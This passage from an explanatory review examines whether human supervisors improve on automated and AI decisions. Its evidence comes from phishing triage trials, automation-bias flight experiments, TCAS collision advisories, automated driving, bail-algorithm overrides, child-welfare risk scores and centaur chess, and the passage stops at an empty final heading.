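The most detailed trial of AI-assisted triage comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked alone, while others saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons and had the emails it classified as malicious placed first in their queue.

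The agent made no errors on the 93 emails in the study, so Bono switched its verdict on some of them to see how analysts would react. In normal use, the agent closes the reports it doesn't flag, and analysts see only the flagged emails, which gives them a human veto over those flags. The table shows Bono's results for this arrangement. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity.

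| | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 42% | 79% | 0.53 |
| Agent alone, no errors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Analysts with this agent | 100% | 88% | 0.93 |
| Agent alone, with planted errors | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Analysts with this agent | 88% | 70% | 0.77 |

Bono emphasises the team's large gain over analysts working alone. Bono does not compare the team with the agent alone, but in the paper's figures the team had the lower F1 both times. For every 100 malicious emails, the agent with planted errors would find 80 and raise 20 false alarms, while the team would find about 70 and raise about 10. The team would therefore miss about 10 more attacks to avoid about 10 false alarms, which is a bad trade if a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. The experiment paid analysts four times as much for recognising a malicious email as a harmless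 one.

The study contained only 11 malicious emails, so the agent's perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. The planted false alarms were ordinary harmless emails falsely labeled malicious, and analysts may find them easier or harder to reject than the agent's real mistakes.

The agent's verdicts made analysts less alert. They missed 46% of the malicious emails it had supposedly cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17% of the same emails. The agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails. Analysts who checked every email would still catch about 11 of those 20, but they would raise about 100 more false alarms. Analysts with the agent also found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the agent removing harmless emails from the queue and the rest to its verdicts and explanations.

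Independent studies offer less evidence on accuracy. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describes a field study of 45 analysts at one centre who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They most often asked it to explain commands or help with writing. According to *REFINE* (2026), analysts mainly use language models to understand alerts, and seldom to decide how to respond. Such help could make analysts faster or more accurate, but counting queries cannot show whether it does.

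Other papers test the software without real analysts. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports team gains with simulated analysts, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also uses simulation, leaving a human trial for later. As recently as October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* described reliable first-line triage by language-model agents as largely unexplored.

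A second AI may not be a good substitute for a human reviewer. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language-model agent the payments that a fraud classifier had classified with low confidence. The agent could look up the classifier's score, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, though it gave a coherent reason each time. This was a student's study of synthetic payments, but it suggests that a bank should not judge a reviewer by how convincing its reasons sound.

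### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these comparisons require knowing the right answers, but companies learn only some of them in daily operations. If a shop approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputes the charge, but the shop may never find out whether a customer it blocked was honest. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not tell from the retailer's data how many wrongly blocked customers paid another way, so they assumed that half did.

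In network security, by contrast, the missing outcomes are those of dismissed alerts. Investigating an alert often reveals whether the attack was real, but a dismissed attack stays unknown unless its effects come to light. Analysts who dismiss too many alerts can therefore look accurate for a long time. Breast screening partly solves this problem by tracking interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, which reveal many of the tumours that radiologists missed. Network intruders, however, try to hide the signs of a successful attack.

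Missing outcomes also make it hard to compare a human-AI team with the model alone. If an analyst blocks a payment that the model would have approved, the shop cannot tell whether the block was correct. It could let a random sample of suspicious payments through and count the disputes, though it would have to accept some fraud. A security centre could investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts, but real attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be large. If 10 of 10,000 dismissed alerts were real attacks, a random check of 500 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

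Attackers and fraudsters also change their behaviour. Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that rules based on internet addresses soon become unreliable because malware moves to new ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that criminals who discover lax checks bring more fraud to the site. A test on last year's cases may therefore overstate how well a model would do alone next year, since criminals will have had time to learn what it misses. Analysts may notice a new trick sooner than a model would, but if they examine only alerts, they will not see a fraud designed to score just below the alert threshold.

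## What do aircraft and cars show about supervising a machine that acts?

In most of the studies so far, people judged one case at a time, and nothing happened until they decided. An autopilot or a self-steering car is already acting, and it carries on unless its supervisor stops it. To correct an error, the supervisor must notice it, work out what should happen instead and take over in time. Doing nothing counts as approval, as it does for the operator of an automated air defence system that fires unless someone intervenes.

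Cockpits contain computers that only advise and computers that fly the aircraft, so research on aviation covers both jobs.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether a computerised aid makes people less watchful. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a simple flight simulator. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction 88 times, gave a wrong one 6 times and announced nothing 6 times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

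The experiment measured errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid did not flag a problem, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid when it is wrong. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

The table uses the averages for this experiment from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. The figure marked "about 6" is the total minus the other scores.

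| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid scored 5 points higher than unaided students over all 100 events, so there was augmentation. According to the abstract, the unaided students did better, but this was true for the 12 events that the aid got wrong.

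A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have scored 88, almost the same as the students who had the aid. The students corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors but made mistakes on 5 of the 88 instructions that were correct. They could have beaten the aid by checking the gauges and map, which showed the right answer every time, but they often did not look.

The 3% figure makes unaided students look slightly better than they were, because pressing any button counted as noticing an unannounced event, while only the right button counted for ordinary events. Both groups were scored the same way, so this cannot explain the gap between them.

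The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. People can apparently doubt a machine and still obey it, perhaps because checking takes attention away from other work. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which a "co-pilot" shared the monitoring while doing arithmetic. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Telling people that they must check every instruction made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6 but had no effect on errors of omission.

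### Do professional pilots do better?

Students on a desktop simulator have little training and nothing at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes related experiments with professional pilots, who flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire, besides the warning message, that they could check. When the warning system falsely reported a fire during the flight, virtually all of them still shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

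In a separate study that the magazine mentions, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. The false-fire experiment had no such comparison group, so it does not show how many pilots would have made the same mistake without the message.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that the pilots also tended to remember signs they had expected but that had never appeared when they described their decisions. An accident investigator who asked whether they had checked the machine might therefore get a sincere but false answer. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in this experiment. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

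### What happens when the automation fails?

The aid has so far only given instructions, but a machine can also carry them out, which leaves the person with less to do. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage.

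Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsens with every increase, and 0 if there is no pattern.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
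| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and made people worse at taking over. The workload result was borderline, and two experiments found that more automation made people feel busier.

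Human performance after a breakdown declined most steeply when the machine began choosing actions as well as supplying information. Across that change, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was −0.90. This suggests that people who still have to choose each action stay better prepared to take over. However, the figure seems to come from only two experiments, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how much worse people became.

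Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a more automated design prevents 2 errors per 1,000 cases when it works, but leads to 100 more errors per 1,000 cases in which it breaks down. It reduces errors overall if it breaks down in fewer than about 2% of cases. If an error after a breakdown is a crash and a routine error is a small delay, the acceptable failure rate is far lower.

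The meta-analysis compared people using more automation with people using less. It does not show how the machines would have done alone, so it cannot test for synergy. It also looked at complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than a machine doing the wrong thing with no sign of a fault. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

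*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots operated a simulated weapon manually, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots made the most tracking errors when working manually, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. This is evidence that having a decision to make keeps pilots alert, but tracking errors and response times do not show whether they would stop an attack on the wrong target.

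### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which announces "traffic, traffic" if another aircraft comes too close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but on most aircraft the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

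On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point at the same height, near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 seconds | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
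| 38 seconds | The Tupolev starts to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 22 seconds | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are descending |

One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory, which was to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

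The controller had noticed the danger late and gave his instruction before TCAS had issued an advisory to either aircraft. If both aircraft had followed TCAS, they would have moved apart. The crew's mistake was still understandable, because the controller and TCAS disagreed and the crew had no clear rule for choosing between them. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also found that the Swiss air traffic service had for years let controllers work alone at quiet times of night.

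Pilots still often fail to follow advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours in Europe. They classified only 38% of advisories as followed, while in 58% of cases the pilots ignored the instruction or went the opposite way. Opposite manoeuvres alone made up 34%, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA. Many pilots were just slow, and compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

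Compliance rates depend on what counts as compliance. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A pilot who reacts a few seconds late does not count as fully compliant.

Failing to comply is also not always an error. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* says that the European study did not examine pilots' reasons, and some may have had the other aircraft in sight. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL, which ran the study, admits that it is not well placed to determine whether the wrong responses reduced safety. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) reports that a number of aircraft fly each day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic warnings without advisories,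 so their pilots have no advisory to follow.

### Systems that take the controls

Manufacturers have responded by automating the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow advisories, and its A380 and A350 can fly the required climb or descent without any action by the pilot, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Airbus was worried partly that pilots would react too slowly or in the wrong way. In Pritchett and Fleming's tests, automation raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have taken back control when they saw their aircraft heading towards the traffic.

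A fighter pilot who becomes disoriented or passes out in a hard turn can fly into the ground. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by almost the last possible moment, the computer takes the controls, rolls the wings level, climbs, and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override it by holding down a switch on the control stick.

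In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during training over Arizona and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft up as he was regaining consciousness. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and helped to develop the system, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

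This is the manufacturer's count, and it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. But a warning would have been useless to an unconscious pilot, so a design requiring his approval would probably not have been safer. Waiting until the last moment also reduces false alarms, because a pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so by then. The system's task is also simple, since a pilot almost never wants to fly into a hillside, whereas two aircraft passing close together may both be under control.

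### Supervised cars and driverless taxis

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Engineers call this partial automation, and Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

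American safety regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. They found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts and controls, but by April 2024 the regulators were investigating whether the update worked.

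These investigations show how supervision fails, but we cannot tell whether the cars crashed more or less often than other cars without knowing how far they drove. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on drivers' attention as mixed, with some studies showing that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on. In 2024 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes in the BMW and Nissan models it studied.

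The results for driverless taxis look much better. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, so independent checks matter. Staff can also respond remotely when a taxi requests help, so people still have some influence over these "driverless" cars.

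Crash rates for partly automated cars and driverless taxis don't show whether removing the driver makes a car safer, because the two are used on different roads. Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the taxis have mostly driven on city streets that their operator chose. Suppose ordinary drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in cities. A supervised system that has no effect on safety but does 90% of its driving on motorways would have 1.3 crashes per million miles. A driverless taxi that halves the city rate would have 2, so it would look worse even though it improved safety.

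The vehicles differ too. Waymo's taxis carry several kinds of sensor and are maintained by a company, while a private car may have only cameras and be poorly maintained. American regulators have also required driverless operators to report minor crashes that makers of partly automated cars need not report. A taxi company learns of almost every crash in its fleet, while a carmaker may not hear of one unless the car sends data or somebody complains. A fair test would run the same software on the same roads with and without a supervisor, which neither study did.

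### When can a supervisor help?

The most obvious limit on supervision is time. A car at 110 km/h covers about 90 metres in the three seconds a driver might take to look up, understand the problem and brake. If the software fails to detect a trailer 60 metres ahead, the driver can help only if they were already watching the road, and automation makes that harder to keep doing.

But time is not enough if the person's information is poor. The Tupolev's crew had more than half a minute and working controls, but they relied on a controller whose instruction came before the machine's. The students with the faulty aid had better information than the aid gave them, but many failed to use it. The unconscious F-16 pilot could not have acted on any information. A person can therefore improve on a machine that is already acting only if they have time to respond, information that does not come from the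 machine, and the ability to intervene. The experiments with students and pilots suggest that even then, people will often fail to correct the machine's mistake.

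## When people overrule an algorithm, are they usually right?

A supervisor who accepts every decision a machine makes adds nothing to its accuracy. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overrides help overall only when more than half of them are right.

The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is to improve its results by overruling it. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 cases right and a supervisor reverses 20 of its decisions at random. On average, the supervisor corrects 2 errors and creates 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. To break even, the supervisor would have to choose cases in which the algorithm is wrong half the time, which is five times its usual error rate. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time, its error rate in those cases would have to be 50 times the usual rate.

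In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula. The injury is certain, it almost settles the question, and the formula doesn't include it, partly because broken legs are too rare to show up much in the data. A friend who merely thinks the professor looked tired at lunch has a much weaker reason to override the formula and would probably do better to trust it. The practical question is whether supervisors can tell strong reasons from weak ones.

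### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The law directed the judges to release most people while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. A simple points-based algorithm gave them risk scores and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

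A judge may overrule the algorithm just because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

The difficulty is that judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, who therefore had no chance to misbehave. The researchers solved this in three steps:

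1. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge's low-scoring defendants should have carried about the same average risk. Some judges released nearly all of them, and the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to the rate for the whole low-scoring group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.
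2. They repeated this for different cut-offs on the risk score, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate. At the algorithm's own cut-off, it would have released 84.5% of defendants, and an estimated 13.8% of them would have misbehaved.
3. They compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, allowing for chance variation in the judges' results.

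An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The judges had seen the algorithm's advice, so this compares human-AI teams with AI alone. It can't show whether the advice improved the judges' decisions.

The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% stayed similar when the researchers extended the trends in other ways, counted only violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It rose to 95% when they replaced the points system with a more sophisticated algorithm.

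These results come from one city. In New York, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* The two estimates don't conflict, because Rambachan's is a minimum and concerns judges' predictions rather than their overrides.

### What the better judges did differently

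The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not measure each judge precisely, so they split the judges into a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm and a group that may have done better. Compared with the algorithm, the better group lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 points, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

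Judges' success seems to have depended on how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Most of it came from a written report, which might mention that a defendant was homeless or that an official considered them a threat to others. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports mentioned aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money.

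The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges showed no clear change.

The better judges may have beaten the algorithm partly by changing what defendants did, not only by predicting it. They more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and those conditions may have prevented some misconduct. The researchers call their evidence on why these judges did better suggestive, and it would also fit this explanation.

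### A randomised trial of a risk score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score with a recommendation either to set cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

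| | Judge not shown the score | Judge shown the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score recommended bail, judge chose release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score recommended release, judge chose bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The researchers counted it as an error to release someone who then misbehaved, or to set bail for someone who would have behaved well if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. But since chance decided which cases came with a score, both halves should contain the same share of people who would behave well. If the judge released fewer of these people in one half, then bail must have been set for correspondingly more of them there. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the halves without knowing either rate.

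Seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The researchers could calculate only a range for the error rate of following the score alone, because nobody knows how people the judge did not release would have behaved if they had been released based on the score. Even so, the range showed that following the score alone would have meant setting bail unnecessarily far more often than the judge did. For new violent crime, the overall error rate would also have been significantly higher than the judge's. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

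The judge therefore seems to have been right to overrule the score, whereas most judges in the other study were wrong to overrule theirs. The difference may come mostly from how the judge and the score were compared. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score at its own cut-off, which recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set bail in about 25%. About 5% of arrestees went on to commit a new violent crime. If that is roughly the share who would have done so after release, the score would have recommended unnecessary bail in at least 31% of all cases and the judge would have set it in at least 20%, however well each ranked people by risk. A more lenient cut-off might have removed much of the judge's advantage. The trial shows that the score's recommendations were too harsh by this measure, but not that the judge was better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

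The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the score only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. The results come from one judge's decisions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and the bail study found large differences between judges. The researchers describe the analysis as an illustration of their method because the data were interim.

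### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Meehl's friend knew something the formula left out, but an algorithm can also go wrong because it was given false information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

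A technical fault caused the system to read some records as zero, so some displayed scores were wrong. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest staff had chosen well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the other investigated families.

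Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 34% of all calls marked that way, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But they still investigated the other 57% of the wrongly marked calls.

Staff took the score into account. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. This matters because staff who ignored the score and used their own judgement would also have seemed to correct its errors.

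The staff could correct the score because they had the caller's account and could look up the same records without the fault. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The study measures mistakes mainly against the score the algorithm should have produced. It therefore shows that people can protect a system against faulty data, but not that they would improve on the algorithm when it works properly.

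### Can people rescue an AI on unfamiliar data?

An AI is usually less accurate on cases unlike those in its training data, which should make it easier for a supervisor to improve on its decisions. If accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, the supervisor's overrides break even when the AI is wrong about 1.4 times as often in the overridden cases as it is overall, rather than five times as often.

Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people working with an AI on three prediction tasks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that these people did not outperform the AI alone, even on unfamiliar examples. People who have seldom seen such cases may judge them as poorly as the AI does. Liu and colleagues also let people explore the AI's reasons interactively. People then found the AI more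 useful, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases.

In a related study, Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge GPT-4's answers to questions outside their expertise. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another, people searched the internet to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

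In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This is a sensible way to use private knowledge, but it doesn't require being able to spot the model's mistakes, and it becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

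### Conditions for a useful override

In these studies, overrides helped mainly when people had relevant information that the machine lacked or had received incorrectly. But that information was not enough, since the weaker bail judges read the same kind of reports as the better ones.

Feedback might teach people which facts matter. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about released defendants who later misbehaved, though they did not test this. Such feedback would be one-sided, because a judge who wrongly detains someone never finds out. Hearing only about failures could also make judges harsher, as the news of a violent arrest did, so they would need to hear about released defendants who behaved well too.

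Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. A recommendation may also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. People who follow an algorithm therefore don't necessarily find it convincing.

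Selective use could mean limiting which cases people decide or which people may overrule the algorithm. In Dane County, the best rule the researchers found was to show the judge the score only for arrestees with several high risk ratings, which would have prevented about one error per 100 cases. Limiting who may overrule the algorithm may achieve more. In the bail study, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance), so a court could in principle reserve overrides for judges with good records. The court would need many cases from each judge, because even the hundreds per judge in this study were usually too few to rate a judge reliably.

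Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the best judges use. People would then have less to contribute in ordinary cases, but they would still be needed for facts too rare for an algorithm to learn from, like the professor's broken leg.

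## What is claimed for human-supervised targeting, and what has been tested?

Paul Scharre argues for human-machine teams in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015). He describes machines as fast and precise but "brittle", meaning that they can beat people at a narrow task but fail badly in conditions their programmers did not plan for. People are slower but adapt better, so he expects the best results from combining the two.

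*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides a weapon operator's work into three roles:

- An essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target, such as steering it.
- A moral agent judges whether the attack is worth the harm it may cause.
- A fail-safe stops the weapon if it malfunctions or circumstances change.

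Scharre thinks that machines may become better than people at the essential operator's work, but that the other two roles will be far harder to automate.

His main example comes from the Kosovo war. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E fired a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and nine seconds later he said he was ditching the weapon in a field. The recording later showed a church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

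The officer had a close-up picture that the planners lacked. In other fields, overrides have helped mainly when people had this kind of extra information. But the bad coordinates came from headquarters, not from an AI, so the case does not compare a human-AI team with an AI that had the same camera.

The fail-safe role can also have value that accuracy scores don't measure. Suppose a fault makes an air-defence weapon mistake one type of friendly aircraft for a missile, and ten such aircraft fly past. With nobody watching, the weapon might fire at all ten. Now suppose an operator wrongly approves the first attack, sees the result and shuts the weapon down. The operator was wrong in the only case they judged, but saved the other nine aircraft. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market, which halts trading before one failure leads to many.

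### What happened to centaur chess?

Scharre took the centaur image from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves. In the first match, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 a team of amateurs won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers.

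In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) wrote that human-machine teams were the best chess players and would be the best in combat too. By then, the teams' advantage in chess was in doubt. In a footnote to his own CNAS report, Scharre wrote that people add nothing when they have only 30 to 60 seconds per move, and may introduce errors. He predicted that people would need more and more time per move to contribute, until they added nothing however long they had.

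Something like this seems to have happened in chess. In a 2017 tournament open to both engines and human-computer teams, an engine playing by itself came first and the best team came third. In the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023), Scharre said people no longer add any value in chess and just get in the way. He described Kasparov's newer idea of the human as a "shepherd", who chooses the right AI for a job and leaves the work to it.

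Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, is a possible exception. Computers are legal and, according to *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), necessary. The article recommends studying grandmasters' games and following "a well-honed human plan", so its author clearly thinks people still contribute. But he blames Russian players' poor results mainly on sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers, which suggests hardware matters a lot. Most top-level games are now drawn, so the results show little about what the person adds. Because every serious competitor uses an engine, the tournaments also don't compare teams with an engine alone.

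Chess supports the centaur claim only for a period when people and engines had different strengths and neither was far ahead. As Scharre says in the podcast, war is much more complicated than a board game, so that period may last longer in war. But chess gives no reason to expect it to be permanent.

### Machines in command

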